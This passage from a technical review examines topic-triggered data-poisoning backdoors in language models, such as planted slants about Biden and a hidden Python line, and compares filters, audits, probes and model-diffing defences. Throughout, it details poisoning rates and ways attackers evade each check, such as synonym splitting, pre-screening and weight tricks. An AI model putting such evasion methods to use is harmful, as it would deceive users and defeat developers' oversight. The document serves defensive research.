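The trigger came first on both measures. Ordinary words of praise also scored high and changed many verdicts, so neither measure alone reliably identifies a trigger. The attack also didn't need an odd trigger. On new reviews, it succeeded 93.9 per cent of the time with "Seriously" and 84.8 per cent with "Xylophone".

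In this experiment, the trigger word stood out in the counts before the attack became dangerous. With 1 per cent of the positive reviews poisoned, "seriously" was already a statistical outlier, but adding it changed only 10 per cent of verdicts.

The defence did worse when the attacker also changed labels. Adding "Seriously" to 17 negative reviews and relabelling them as positive was enough to give the attack a success rate above 95 per cent. The word's score moved towards the negative end of the list, where it ranked 639th, or 149th with twice as many poisoned reviews. A shortlist of 100 would have missed it both times. The direction is puzzling, because relabelling should have made the word look positive. Raghuram and colleagues recommend a looser threshold, which means testing more candidates on the model.

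An attacker could also divide the poison among synonyms, such as "seriously", "honestly" and "earnestly", so that each one occurs less often. They expected a looser threshold to catch this too, but they inferred this from the 1 per cent result and didn't run the attack. They did show that a model can respond to a synonym it never saw as a trigger. After training on "Give your honest opinion", it reacted to "Give your truthful opinion" on 99.7 per cent of negative film reviews. A filter counts "honest" and "truthful" as separate words even when the model treats them almost alike.

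The problem is much greater with a topic, because people can raise it in an unlimited number of wordings. Two other parts of the method also stop working. An open-ended answer about Biden's health care plan has no label, so the developer would first need a way to sort answers into favourable and hostile ones. Adding a word to an example also doesn't change its subject. A recipe request with "Biden" added at the end is still a recipe request, and a model that had learned the subject as its trigger would probably answer it normally. The true trigger word would then fail the test meant to confirm it.

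The same problem affects phrases. When the trigger was "tell me seriously", the full phrase worked on 99.2 per cent of negative film reviews and "seriously" alone on 20.9 per cent. Raghuram and colleagues suggest counting pairs and triples of words as well, but they tested the defence only on single-word triggers, using small models that are long out of date.

### Counting Biden and Python in Alpaca

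Counting mentions can still reveal a topic, because the poisoned examples mention it more often than ordinary data does. The table adds the poisoned examples from the experiments by Yan and colleagues to the seven Biden instructions and 131 Python instructions in the clean Alpaca data, on the assumption that every poisoned question names its topic.

| Poisoned examples | Biden questions | Multiple of clean count | Negative answers about Biden | Python questions | Multiple of clean count | Python answers with the planted line |
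|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 33 | 4.7 | 26% | 157 | 1.2 | about 0% |
| 52 | 59 | 8.4 | 40% | 183 | 1.4 | about 0% |
| 260 | 267 | 38 | 44.5% | 391 | 3.0 | 17.1% |
| 520 | 527 | 75 | 44.5% | 651 | 5.0 | 39.6% |

With 520 poisoned examples, Biden goes from almost absent to the subject of one question in a hundred. If the developer knew that a clean file had seven questions about him, even 33 would be far too many to explain by chance.

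But the developer has only the poisoned file and has to guess the normal count from other collections, which vary widely. Python questions made up 0.25 per cent of the clean Alpaca data, while Zhang and colleagues found the word "Python" in 3.9 per cent of English exchanges in WildChat. The counting methods differed slightly, but the figures still suggest that unpoisoned collections can differ about fifteenfold on an ordinary subject.

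A filter that allowed for differences of that size would flag Biden at 260 and 520 poisoned examples. It would miss him at 26 and 52, when 26 and 40 per cent of the model's answers, respectively, were already negative. It would miss Python in every row, because even with 520 poisoned examples Python accounts for about 1.3 per cent of Alpaca's questions, well below its share of WildChat.

A common subject such as Python therefore hides more poison, which partly makes up for the ordinary examples that weaken the attack.

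### Why a spike is weak evidence

Even if a filter flags "Biden", that is little evidence that the data is poisoned. Yan and colleagues trained a control model on the same Biden questions with ordinary answers, and it picked up almost no slant. Because the questions were the same, counting their words could not distinguish its training file from the poisoned one.

Developers often add topical data on purpose. A collection of civics questions would make politicians' names unusually common, a bank's customer-service records would do the same for the bank's name, and a coding collection would do the same for the word "Python". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer merges twenty collections and finds 300 unusually common terms, one of which is a planted trigger. A flagged term picked at random then has about a 0.3 per cent chance of being the trigger. The list still helps the developer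 decide which examples to examine first.

A crude alternative would be to delete every example that mentions a flagged term. For Biden in Alpaca, this would remove 520 poisoned examples and only seven ordinary ones. For Python, it would remove all 131 ordinary questions, leaving the model with no practice in the language at this stage of training. Doing this for all 300 terms in the invented example would remove whole subjects from the data, and users who ask about them would get worse answers.

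Deleting every question that names Biden could also leave part of the attack in place. If one in ten of the 520 poisoned questions referred to him without naming him, 52 would remain, while the ordinary questions that named him would be gone. Fifty-two poisoned examples can be enough for a strong slant, though most of the 52 in the original attack presumably did name him. Removing ordinary examples also strengthens the remaining poison, as Yan and colleagues found when they removed Alpaca's clean Python questions.

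Adding ordinary examples works better than deleting suspicious ones. With 0.5 per cent of the data poisoned, the share of Python answers with the planted line fell from 17.1 to 5.5 per cent when ordinary Python questions rose from 0.25 to 0.75 per cent of the data. It fell to 1.2 per cent when they made up 1 per cent, or about 520 questions. However, Yan and colleagues noted that a developer can cover the popular programming languages but not every controversial subject, and that the extra data makes training more expensive.

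### Years and dates

When a service writes the date into every system message, the year appears in every request, so it is neither rare nor surprising. After the words "the current year is", only a few numbers are likely, so "2024" would hardly raise the perplexity. Deleting it would leave a broken sentence and probably give it a negative ONION score. A developer could disable a trigger that depends on the date line by deleting the whole line, but the model would then lack the current date.

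Whether word counts reveal a date trigger depends on the year the attacker chooses. In data written in 2026, "2026" is so common that a few hundred extra mentions would be hard to notice. The date Zhao and colleagues used, 4 July 2031, would stand out. A distant year helps the attacker because few ordinary examples contain it and compete with the poisoned ones, but its rarity also makes it easier to find. A developer can list every future date in the training data and read the examples that contain one.

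The label-based score would easily find a year trigger if the labels existed. In Kumar's training data, no other word could separate the safe code from the vulnerable code better than the year. But the developer would first have to know which pieces of code were vulnerable, and word counts can't identify them.

Triggers that rely on recent news contain no date. A scoring model trained before the events would probably assign a low probability to a name such as Omicron, but it would assign an equally low probability to every unpoisoned headline from the same months. The argument that filters miss date triggers rests on this kind of reasoning about how filters work. A measured detection rate for a date in its normal place would be better evidence.

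### Measured detection rates

*AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of backdoors that a language-model agent builds with little human help, provides the most direct measurement for triggers made of ordinary words. In one experiment, the agent produced training examples that taught a model to recommend McDonald's whenever a question contained the words "fast food". Li and colleagues also built versions of older attacks with the same target behaviour. GPT-4 then judged whether each poisoned question contained a trigger and, separately, rated how hard the trigger was to notice from 1 to 5, with 5 the hardest. The activation rates are for Llama 3.1 8B, trained on 200 poisoned and 1,000 clean examples.

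| Trigger | Example | Caught by GPT-4 | Stealth rating | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense word | "BadMagic" at a random point in the question | nearly 100% | 2.03 | 94.7% |
| Fixed phrase | "Discussing OpenAI" before a question about food | 40–70% | 3.16 | 96.9% |
| Several inserted words | "OpenAI" or "2025" in an unrelated question | 40–70% | 3.35 | 96.7% |
| Ordinary category | "fast food" in a question about fast food | 5–8% | 5.00 | 96.3% |

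When a company name or a year was irrelevant to the question, GPT-4 detected it as a trigger about half the time. Detection fell sharply only when the question was about the trigger, so familiarity alone was not enough to hide it.

Li and colleagues used GPT-4 to rate stealth and did not test perplexity scores or word counts. The rating was meant to detect much the same things, though, since its instructions covered rare words, poor grammar, phrases that didn't fit the subject and words in odd positions.

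The 5 to 8 per cent figure also needs caution because the agent had already checked its own examples for awkward triggers, rewriting or discarding them over as many as three rounds. The questions GPT-4 saw had therefore passed a similar test. To interpret the figure fairly, we would also need to know how often GPT-4 flags clean questions. If it wrongly flags 5 per cent of those, it detected almost none of the backdoored questions.

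The experiment does not show that the model learned a topic, because every poisoned question contained the exact words "fast food" and the model may have learned only that string. A clean model already recommended McDonald's in 33.4 per cent of its answers, so poisoning raised the rate by about 63 points. Poisoning had similar effects in other categories, raising mentions of Tesla in answers about electric cars from 35.9 to 93.2 per cent and mentions of Starbucks in answers about coffee shops from 26.2 to 95.4 per cent.

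About a sixth of the training examples were poisoned, so simply counting phrases would have put "fast food" near the top of the list. An outsider probably couldn't supply that large a share. With 10 poisoned examples instead of 200, the activation rate on Llama 3.1 was 60.7 per cent.

Li and colleagues also uploaded their poisoned data to OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service, and whatever screening it applied did not stop the attack. Ten poisoned examples gave GPT-4o mini an activation rate of 47 per cent, and 100 gave it 98 per cent.

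Other claims that topic triggers evade these filters are untested arguments. Min and colleagues reason that a trigger common in ordinary text need not look rare, and they left token-level defences out of their comparison because the results would be "non-diagnostic". Their reasoning holds for perplexity but not for word counts. Half of the 200 training questions in their own experiment were about Entity-X, so even the simplest word count would have revealed the pattern. Yan and colleagues did not test a word filter either. They tried a filter that rates the quality of each answer and an added instruction telling the finished model to avoid bias.

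### Odd words in the answers

Filters that look for the trigger usually check the questions, but the target behaviour is in the answers, which can contain odd words even when the trigger doesn't. The planted line in the Python attack printed the slang word "pwned". A program that listed unusual strings in the answers would have found it hundreds of times in the training data, always in Python code. This search would work only because Yan and colleagues chose a conspicuous line. An attacker who planted a subtle security flaw would leave no such string.

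Brand names are less distinctive. A developer who counted which words in the answers go with which words in the questions would find McDonald's in nearly all the answers about fast food, compared with about a third of a clean model's answers. But a harmless set of restaurant reviews from a town with one burger chain could give a similar result.

Word counts are least able to detect slanted prose. In the gun-violence answer from Yan and colleagues, the slant was a remark that many critics thought Biden's proposals inadequate. "Critics" and "inadequate" appear in many fair answers about politics, and a fair answer to a question about objections to his policy would use them too. Whether they amount to a slant depends on what the user asked, so filters that rate each answer against its question have more information to use.

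## Checks that look at meaning instead of words

A reader who sees a question with its answer can notice that the two do not fit, even if every word is ordinary. Some defences use a language model to check the training data for such mismatches. Others test the trained model by comparing its answers with those of other models or by examining how training changed its weights.

### Rating every answer

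Yan and colleagues expected their poisoned examples to look slightly wrong because the virtual prompt that shaped each answer is missing from its question. They had ChatGPT rate from 0 to 5 how accurately each training answer responded to its question, and dropped every example below a cut-off. They took the rating prompt and the cut-off from AlpaGasus, an earlier project that retrained Alpaca on its best-rated examples. About 9,200 of the 52,002 examples remained.

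They published the size and poisoning rate of each filtered data set, and multiplying the two gives the number of poisoned examples that passed the filter. The table also shows how GPT-4 rated, from 1 to 10, the answers that text-davinci-003 gave to the test questions when the virtual prompt was openly included in its input. text-davinci-003 is the model that wrote the poisoned examples.

| Attack | Quality of text-davinci-003's slanted answers | Poisoned examples kept, out of 520 | Share kept | Poisoning rate after filtering |
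|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive about Joe Biden | 7.2 | 106 | 20% | 1.14% |
| Positive about abortion | 6.9 | 83 | 16% | 0.90% |
| Negative about abortion | 6.7 | 64 | 12% | 0.70% |
| Positive about OpenAI | 6.0 | 12 | 2% | 0.13% |
| Negative about Joe Biden | 5.7 | 14 | 3% | 0.15% |
| Negative about OpenAI | 4.7 | 3 | 0.6% | 0.03% |
| Extra line in Python code | not rated | 6 | 1% | 0.07% |

The filter kept about 18 per cent of the clean examples. It removed nearly all the poisoned examples when their slanted answers were poor, but when the answers were good it removed them at about the same rate as clean data. Examples praising Biden passed slightly more often than clean ones, so filtering slightly raised the share of poison in the data, though the difference was small enough to be chance.

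That failure did little harm, because most of the "poisoned" answers were close to what the model would have written anyway. Without the virtual prompt, text-davinci-003 already answered 86.5 per cent of the questions about Biden positively, and the prompt raised the share to 98.0 per cent.

Abortion is a more serious case because the virtual prompt raised positive answers from 40.5 to 83.5 per cent, while their quality fell only from 7.5 to 6.9. The trained models' answers show how this can happen. Asked about abortion's long-term effects, the positively slanted Alpaca listed much the same physical and psychological risks as the clean one, then added that many people find it a positive experience. This made the answer fuller without adding anything plainly false, and GPT-4 gave the slanted answer 8 and the clean one 7.

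Rating answers one at a time cannot reveal the poison in such data, because each answer is acceptable by itself and the problem is that 520 of them lean the same way. A filter could instead group the training answers by subject and measure how uniformly each group leans. Yan and colleagues did not try this, and the filter would need some estimate of how an unpoisoned group leans.

Retraining on the filtered data reduced four attacks to about the level of a clean model: the Python line, both slants on OpenAI and the negative slant on Biden. The other three weakened but did not disappear.

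The negative Biden result is surprising if the poisoning rate is what counts. Fourteen poisoned examples in 9,170 is a rate of 0.15 per cent, and in the full data set 0.1 per cent had been enough to turn 40 per cent of the answers negative. But 14 is only about half of 26, the smallest number of poisoned examples the researchers had tried, so the number may matter more than the share. The surviving examples were probably also the mildest of the original 520.

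The same filter discarded more than four in five clean examples. That loss was acceptable for Alpaca, since AlpaGasus had set out to show that a smaller, better-rated set trains a better model. A developer whose data is already good would lose more useful examples. The ratings came from a 2023 model, and a newer one would probably catch more awkward answers, but a fluent answer that takes a defensible side would still contain no flaw for it to mark down. An attacker can also screen the examples in advance, as the agent in the study by Li and colleagues did when it rewrote or discarded its own awkward questions.

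Yan and colleagues considered a more drastic defence, in which a trusted model writes new answers to every question in the data. This would discard the attacker's answers, but they did not test it because it would also change the source, and so possibly the quality, of all the clean answers.

### Adding ordinary answers

A developer can also leave the poison in place and outnumber it with ordinary examples on the same subject. Yan and colleagues held the poison at 0.5 per cent of the data, or 260 examples, and varied the number of ordinary examples. Earlier sections gave some of their results, and the table gives the whole series. The third column is a simple prediction, the rate without added examples (44.5 per cent) multiplied by the poisoned share of the examples on the subject.

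| Ordinary examples on the subject | Poisoned share of the subject | Predicted negative answers about Biden | Observed negative answers about Biden | Answers with the extra Python line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 44.5% | 44.5% | 29.3% |
| 130 | 67% | 29.7% | 29.0% | 17.1% |
| 260 | 50% | 22.3% | 21.5% | 14.0% |
| 390 | 40% | 17.8% | 14.5% | 5.5% |
| 520 | 33% | 14.8% | 13.0% | 1.2% |

(Alpaca's own seven Biden questions are too few to affect the shares.)

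For Biden, the prediction stays within sampling error at every step. The model seems to have slanted its answers roughly in proportion to how often its training examples on the subject did. If the proportion holds as more ordinary examples are added, the slant never quite reaches zero. Bringing negative answers down to 2 per cent would take about 5,500 ordinary examples, more than a tenth of Alpaca's data set, to counter 260 poisoned ones on a single subject.

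The Python line disappeared much faster than this rule predicts, possibly because a program either contains the line or doesn't, whereas a slant can be stronger or weaker. Once most of the programs are ordinary, the extra line may rarely be the model's most likely next output. If so, dilution would work better against distinct actions than against shades of opinion.

The difference matters because controversial subjects are also harder to cover than programming languages. At 520 examples per subject, covering just a hundred politicians, companies and moral questions would double the size of Alpaca, and 13 per cent of the model's answers about Biden would still be negative. The developer must also trust the source of the added answers.

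Filtering can weaken dilution by removing clean examples about the trigger topic. If the filter kept Alpaca's Biden and Python questions at its average rate, about one of the seven Biden questions and 23 of the 131 Python questions would remain. Any poisoned examples that passed the filter would then be diluted by fewer clean ones. A developer who uses both would do better to filter first and add ordinary examples afterwards.

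### Comparing a model with its peers

Someone who downloads a finished model usually has no training data to filter. Min and colleagues, who planted a slant against a public figure they call Entity-X, also proposed RAVEN (Response Anomaly Vigilance), an audit that only requires asking the model questions. It looks for questions that the model answers the same way every time while other models answer differently.

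The auditor begins with a list of subjects. Min and colleagues chose twelve, including vaccination, immigration policy, atheism, Tesla and Entity-X, and paired each with three perspectives, which for feminism were support, opposition and a neutral view. GPT-4o wrote ten differently worded questions for each pair, making 360 questions. Each model then answered every question six times, at a setting that lets the answers vary.

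GPT-4o-mini sorted the six answers by meaning. It took two answers at a time and judged whether each implied the other. If both did, the answers went into the same cluster, however differently they were worded. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over the clusters:

$$
SE = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i
$$

where *K* is the number of clusters and *pᵢ* the share of the answers in cluster *i*. If all six answers mean the same thing, the entropy is zero. Min and colleagues treated a value of 0.3 or less as suspiciously uniform. They also tried other cut-offs and found that the number of flagged cases did not change between 0.2 and 0.4, which they took as a sign that the method is robust. The possible values of the entropy explain this stability.

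| How six answers divide | Semantic entropy | Lowest cut-off tried that admits it | Cases flagged at that cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six together | 0 | 0.2 | 14 |
| Five and one | 0.45 | 0.5 | 17 |
| Four and two | 0.64 | 0.8 | 25 |
| Three and three | 0.69 | 0.8 | 25 |

With six answers, no value between 0 and 0.45 can occur, so every cut-off from 0.2 to 0.4 requires all six answers to agree.

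The last stage compares the models. RAVEN takes one answer from each model's largest cluster and checks which of these contradict or fail to imply one another. A model's divergence, from 0 to 100, combines the share of other models that disagree with it and the strength of the disagreement. Its confidence is 100 when the entropy is zero and falls as the entropy rises. The suspicion score is

$$
S = 0.4 \times \text{confidence} + 0.6 \times \text{divergence}
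$$

The audit flags a model's answer to a question if the entropy is low and at least 60 per cent of the other models disagree. With five models in the audit, this means at least three of the other four. Min and colleagues then listed the cases that scored 85 or more.

One question was whether any philosophical arguments support being uncertain about vaccination. Mistral 7B consistently answered no. The other four models all answered yes, and most named some arguments, such as scepticism or the precautionary principle. Confidence and divergence were both 100, so the score was also 100. On a question about how Entity-X's public behaviour had affected his reputation, Llama 3.1's answers were consistently negative, and three of the other four models disagreed. Its divergence was 75, so its score was 40 + 45 = 85, just enough for the list.

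The audit covered GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 2 7B Chat, Mistral 7B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It flagged at least one model on nine of the twelve subjects, all except Amazon, McDonald's and AI. However, it flagged only 14 of the 1,800 combinations of model and question, or 0.8 per cent. Three of these cases were on climate change, two each on Tesla, government surveillance and immigration, and one on each of the other five subjects. One flagged answer out of the 150 combinations on a subject is weak evidence that a model has a settled slant on it.

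The ten wordings for each pair should guard against this, because a real slant ought to appear under several of them. But the score applies to one wording at a time, so a model can score high without showing the same slant when the question is reworded. Counting how many of the ten wordings a model fails would be a stricter test using the same answers.

An outlier can also be right. GPT-4o produced several of the highest scores by arguing that a cautious or balanced position on climate policy understates the urgency of the science. The other four were much smaller open models, and their agreement with one another does not show which answer was better. Min and colleagues state that a flag calls for review and proves neither poisoning nor error. They read all the high-scoring cases by hand and found that the answers did differ in substance. This supports the sorting step but not any particular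 explanation of the difference.

A more direct test used the models with the planted slant against Entity-X. The audit flagged all the relevant questions for the Mistral and Llama 2 versions, 83.3 per cent for the Qwen version and 71.4 per cent for Llama 3.1. The last figure can't be a share of all 30 questions about Entity-X, so it must come from a smaller set, such as five out of seven. The audit also flagged Llama 3.1 when slanted examples made up 25 or 75 per cent of its training data instead of half.

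The copies without the slant still scored low in this test. But the clean Llama 3.1 had already been flagged once in the main audit for negativity about the same person. An auditor who saw only that flag would not know whether it came from an attack or from ordinary training.

These planted slants were also blunt, and many answers used the same dismissive phrases. Yan and colleagues used a virtual prompt that called for a subtle slant where appropriate. Their model might name a different critic or complaint in each of six answers. Answers with different complaints do not imply one another, so they would fall into separate clusters and would not look slanted. Shorter answers, or a judge that groups answers by attitude towards the subject instead of by full meaning, might avoid this.

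RAVEN also tests only the subjects on its list, so an auditor who has not thought to include a politician will not find a slant against them. A longer list would add only modest computing time, since the researchers generated and analysed all 10,800 answers in about eight hours on one graphics processor. If several of the compared models had trained on the same poisoned data, they would agree with one another, and the unpoisoned model could look like the outlier. The researchers also replaced GPT-4o-mini with an open 14-billion-parameter judge and got exactly the same flags, while judges with 3 and 7 billion parameters missed two or three of the 17.

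### Removing a slant without locating it

If an audit raises suspicion, or a model's owner wants to be safe, the simplest response is to ask the model for accurate, unbiased answers. Yan and colleagues did this by adding a sentence to every request. On the poisoned Alpaca, the added sentence barely affected the slant in the answers, though it made the inserted Python line somewhat less common. It worked better on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which follows instructions well, but 12 per cent of that model's answers about Biden were still negative, down from 29 per cent.

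Other methods change the model or its output. The four researchers behind RAVEN proposed one such method, CROW, in 2024. It is based on the observation that a trigger makes a backdoored model's internal state change more abruptly from layer to layer than ordinary text does. CROW briefly retrains the model on clean examples to keep these changes smooth, so the defender needs neither the trigger nor the poisoned data. Its developers report that it sharply reduced the success rates of several attacks, including ones that steer the model's sentiment.

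CleanGen, also from 2024, uses a second model to check each token as the suspect model generates it. If the suspect model assigns a token a much higher probability than the second model does, CleanGen replaces it with the second model's choice. This does not change the suspect model's weights.

Das and colleagues tested both methods on their slanted versions of Llama 2 and reached a less favourable conclusion than CROW's developers. They found that removing the backdoor either reduced the model's general ability or took a lot of computation. Both results can be correct.

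The studies differ in the attacks they consider. In their most extreme setting, Das and colleagues poisoned every training example, which may spread the slant evenly through the model's behaviour. A method that smooths out sudden internal changes would then have little effect.

The papers also measure success differently. A success rate is the share of answers that show the target behaviour, so it drops when answers become fair, but also when they become vague or short. Das and colleagues instead scored how negative each answer was, and they counted a model ruined by the removal method as a success for the attacker. CROW has a setting for how strongly it enforces smoothness, and a user who doesn't know the trigger can't directly tell when it is strong enough. They may set it too low, or raise it until it damages the model.

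CleanGen needs extra compute because two models have to run for every answer. It should work better against a planted print statement, which is very improbable to the second model and easy to replace, than against a sentence about critics who find a policy inadequate. That sentence contains no single token that would be improbable to a clean model, so the comparison may let all of it through. Lowering the threshold would catch more of it, but more of each answer would then come from the second model, which the user could have used alone.

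### Probes and live monitors

An owner with access to the weights can look for the backdoor inside the model. The simplest tool is a linear probe, a classifier applied to the model's internal activations. To build one, a researcher collects pairs of texts that differ mainly in the property to be detected, such as statements that the speaker is or isn't doing something harmful, and finds the direction in the activations that separates them. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, probes built from generic pairs like these can detect when a model like those in *Sleeper Agents* is about to misbehave.

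These probes are appealing for topic triggers because the pairs used to build them need not mention the trigger. But a probe for harmful intent is suited to a model that is about to write exploitable code. It may miss one that is about to mention a politician's critics, because the model may represent the slanted answer as a good answer. To look for slant, the auditor would have to build pairs for slant, and telling planted slant from a fair critical summary may be as hard for the probe as it is for a reader.

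A related method, Watch the Weights, monitors a model while people use it. It finds the internal directions that fine-tuning changed most, records how strongly ordinary requests activate them, and flags any request outside that range. According to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, it catches between 56 and 100 per cent of requests with a backdoor trigger and wrongly flags at most 1 per cent of the others. Topic triggers probably weaken it because, unlike odd strings, they appear in ordinary requests. If the trigger is Biden and the developer records the normal range on real traffic, that range will include the activations from questions about him. The developer could leave out one subject at a time when recording the range, but would then need a list of subjects again.

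### Comparing a model with its original

Many fine-tuned models start from a public model, and an auditor who has both can compare them to look for what the fine-tuning changed, a method called model diffing. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested several versions of this method on five backdoors in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. Two of the backdoors had no trigger phrase. One made the model bring up whales when asked anything about classical music, and the other made it give a negative view of Elon Musk when asked anything about him.

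Both backdoors worked and were fairly precise. The music model mentioned whales in answer to 79 per cent of new questions about classical music and 2 per cent of other questions. Its training data included ordinary answers about other kinds of music, which probably made it more precise. The Musk model gave negative answers to all the new questions about him and to 1 per cent of other questions.

The model in the Musk experiment also linked the slant to the person, not just to his name. The training questions referred to him by name and by descriptions such as "the Tesla CEO". When the researchers used a description that had not appeared in training, "the SpaceX founder", 97 per cent of the answers were still negative. A model that had seen only his name in training might not make this link.

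All the methods produce ranked lists of words that the fine-tuned model favours more than the original, and they differ in where they look. Diff Mining compares the two models' predictions for the next word in ordinary text. The Activation Difference Lens compares their internal states on such text. The third approach needs no text, because it subtracts the original weights from the new ones:

$$
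\Delta W = W_{\text{fine-tuned}} - W_{\text{original}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}
$$

The right-hand side breaks the change into parts. In each part, *vᵢ* is a pattern in a layer's internal signals, *uᵢ* is what the layer now adds to the model's running state when that pattern appears, and *σᵢ* is the strength of the addition. The auditor keeps the strongest parts and translates each *uᵢ* into vocabulary words. Direct translation is unreliable in the middle layers because later layers transform the signal before it becomes a word. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore used a lens, a matrix that estimates what a signal at a given layer becomes by the last layer. Their best version, the J++-lens, averages the estimate over groups of similar activations to reduce noise.

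A harder version of the test uses a second copy of each backdoored model, trained with a penalty that pushed the planted words' probability close to zero on inputs without the trigger. The table shows the rank of the highest-ranked whale word in each method's list of 72,558 words, where 1 is the top. These figures are for a model with the same whale behaviour but an artificial string as its trigger.

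| Method | What it compares | Backdoored model | Copy trained to hide the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diff Mining | Predictions | 1 | 8,582 |
| Activation Difference Lens | Internal states | 131 | 13,983 |
| Activation Difference Lens with J++-lens | Internal states | 2 | 368 |
| Weight difference | Weights | 28 | 17 |
| Weight difference with J++-lens | Weights | 1 | 1 |

Results were similar for the classical-music model. Diff Mining ranked a whale word first on the ordinary version but missed it on the copy trained to hide it, while the weight difference with the J++-lens did better than the other weight methods. Whale words did not rise in any of the lists for a control model trained on the same music questions with ordinary answers. Across all the backdoors, the best method placed a target word in its first ten in 11 of 12 settings. Four of the 12 settings had a topic or a person as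 the trigger, so the method failed on at most one of those four.

Model diffing can therefore work without a trigger phrase, but in these experiments it found only the behaviour, not the trigger. An auditor who sees "whale" at the top of a list learns that fine-tuning taught the model something about whales, but not that this is connected to classical music. The auditor could then ask the model about many subjects and look for whales in the answers, which is much easier than looking for an unknown behaviour.

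Slanted opinions are harder to detect. No single word names the behaviour of the Musk model, so Petrowitsch and colleagues scored each method by the highest-ranked of twelve words of negative judgement, such as "reckless" and "erratic". They chose these words by comparing the backdoored model's answers with those of its control, which an auditor could not do, and they describe the ranking as a way to compare methods, not as a detector. An auditor who saw "reckless" near the top of a list would still have to guess whom it referred to, and a milder slant might raise only words such as "critics" or "however".

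The researchers also searched for the trigger itself by testing each word in the vocabulary against the parts of the network that read incoming text. This search ranks the trigger first or second unless the hidden behaviour dominates the training data, in which case the words of the behaviour rank first. Because the search tests single words, it may not suit a topic like classical music, whose signal would be divided among composers, instruments and concert halls.

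An attacker can evade the weight method too. One way is to rearrange a layer's internal units, which doesn't change the model's behavior but makes the subtraction produce large differences everywhere. Another is to train only the parts that read the model's running state, which leaves the parts the method examines unchanged. Neither trick works against Diff Mining or the Activation Difference Lens, and the penalty that defeats those two hardly affects the weight method. An auditor would do best to run both kinds of check, although an attacker might also combine the tricks.

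About a fifth of the training examples in the two topic experiments were poisoned, roughly 500 out of 2,400. An outsider who hides 52 examples among 52,000 would change the model much less, and that change would be mixed with those from ordinary instruction tuning. None of these experiments shows whether the planted word would still rank at the top under those conditions.

### Searching the weights for a trigger phrase

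*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* goes directly after the trigger and never runs the suspect model. Its method also begins with the difference between the suspect's weights and those of a trusted model. For each token in the vocabulary, it measures how strongly the changed weights in the early layers respond to that token. For a token *k* at layer *l*, the response is

$$
\sigma_l(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_l|} \sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}_l} \lVert \Delta W_l^{M}\, x_l[k] \rVert
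$$

where *x*ₗ[*k*] is the form in which the token reaches that layer in the original model, and the sum runs over the set of matrices 𝓜ₗ that read the layer's input. On its own, this number is almost useless, because any fine-tuning of the same original tends to amplify the same tokens. Two unrelated clean models gave responses with a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore trains several clean models and converts each response into a standard score, which shows how far the suspect lies from the clean average for that token.

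Each trigger in the experiments was a fixed phrase, such as "Quartz ledger:", that made the model agree with a user's wrong answer. The training data contained decoy phrases that shared words with the trigger but came with honest answers, so finding an unusual prefix was not enough. The method's top-ranked token was part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors across two small models, the 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 and GPT-2 medium.

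This result does not show that the method works on topics, because every trigger was a phrase. The models in the main tests also had no more than half a billion parameters. If a model had learned to slant its answers whenever it saw the token "Biden", that token might stand out just as "ledger" did. The clean models used for comparison would have to include some trained on ordinary Biden questions, or the score might only show that the suspect model had been trained on more text about him. A topic that people can raise in many different words would spread the signal over many tokens, and according to the paper, its statistic works least well on common tokens.

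Model size is another concern. The paper cites a related detector that classifies models as clean or poisoned from their weights alone. It separated the two perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters, but its score fell to 0.65 at 7 billion, where 0.5 is guessing. Alpaca and most of the other models with planted topic slants have at least 7 billion parameters.

The method can also fail against an attacker who knows how it works. When training penalized the statistic that the method computes, the backdoor remained fully effective, and the method did not identify the trigger in either of the two designs tested. The trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places that the method examines, but tokens with higher scores elsewhere displaced it in the final answer. Reporting the top candidate from each place would have recovered the trigger, but it would also have left about ten candidates to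 check for every model, including the clean ones.

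## Telling a planted trigger from ordinary topical bias

An audit can show that a model's answers change on a certain subject, but it is harder to show that somebody caused the change on purpose. Models pick up slants from their pre-training text, the people who wrote their training answers, and company policy, and these ordinary slants can look the same in the answers as planted ones. Researchers also disagree about what to call planted slants.

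### Backdoor, targeted poisoning or divergence

Yan and colleagues use the word "backdoor" throughout their paper, but they say in a footnote that they use it loosely. Strictly, they write, their method belongs to "targeted poisoning attacks", a category from a 2023 survey by Cinà and colleagues. They say it differs from most backdoor attacks because the trigger is the core meaning of the input.

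If a trigger is a meaningless string such as "cf" in a film review, a tester can delete it without changing what the review says, so any change in the model's label must come from the trigger. But removing Joe Biden from a question about his health care plan changes the question. Replacing him with Donald Trump doesn't solve this, because a fair answer about Trump's plan would also be different. The tester therefore has no two inputs that differ only in the trigger, and part of any change in the answer may be legitimate.

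The argument is weaker for dates. A tester can change the year in a system message without changing the request, so in this respect a year works like an inserted string. A topic can also work this way if it is irrelevant to the task, as when a system message says some software is for a company in Tibet.

Das and colleagues define a backdoor as an implanted hidden behaviour that specific inputs trigger, and they call it semantic when the trigger lies in the meaning of the input. By that definition, the attack of Yan and colleagues is a backdoor, and they call it the state of the art of its type. Their usage is based on what the attacker does and what the victim experiences, which hardly differ between token and topic triggers. It also let them test both kinds of attack against the same removal methods. The definition is hard to apply in an audit because "implanted" and "hidden" describe how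 the behaviour got into the model. Das and colleagues had implanted the behaviour themselves, but an auditor of somebody else's model doesn't know how it got there.

Min and colleagues define only what an auditor can measure, which they call concept-conditioned semantic divergence. For a model *M*, a concept ψ and a set of answers *A*, such as all negative answers, it is

$$
\Delta_{\psi,A}(M) = P(M(x) \in A \mid \psi \text{ in } x) - P(M(x) \in A \mid \psi \text{ not in } x)
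$$

Min and colleagues make no claim about what causes a large Δ. They compare their flags to response styles in surveys, where people may agree with a statement or give the socially approved answer for many reasons. Poisoning could produce a large Δ, but so could a biased corpus or what other researchers call prescriptive pull, a tendency of models to sample answers close to an implicit ideal of a concept. An auditor can estimate Δ for any model, but a large value may not be the result of an attack.

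Calling a slant a backdoor is therefore a claim about how the slant arose. A measured difference in answers is not enough to establish that claim, as the figures for an unpoisoned model show.

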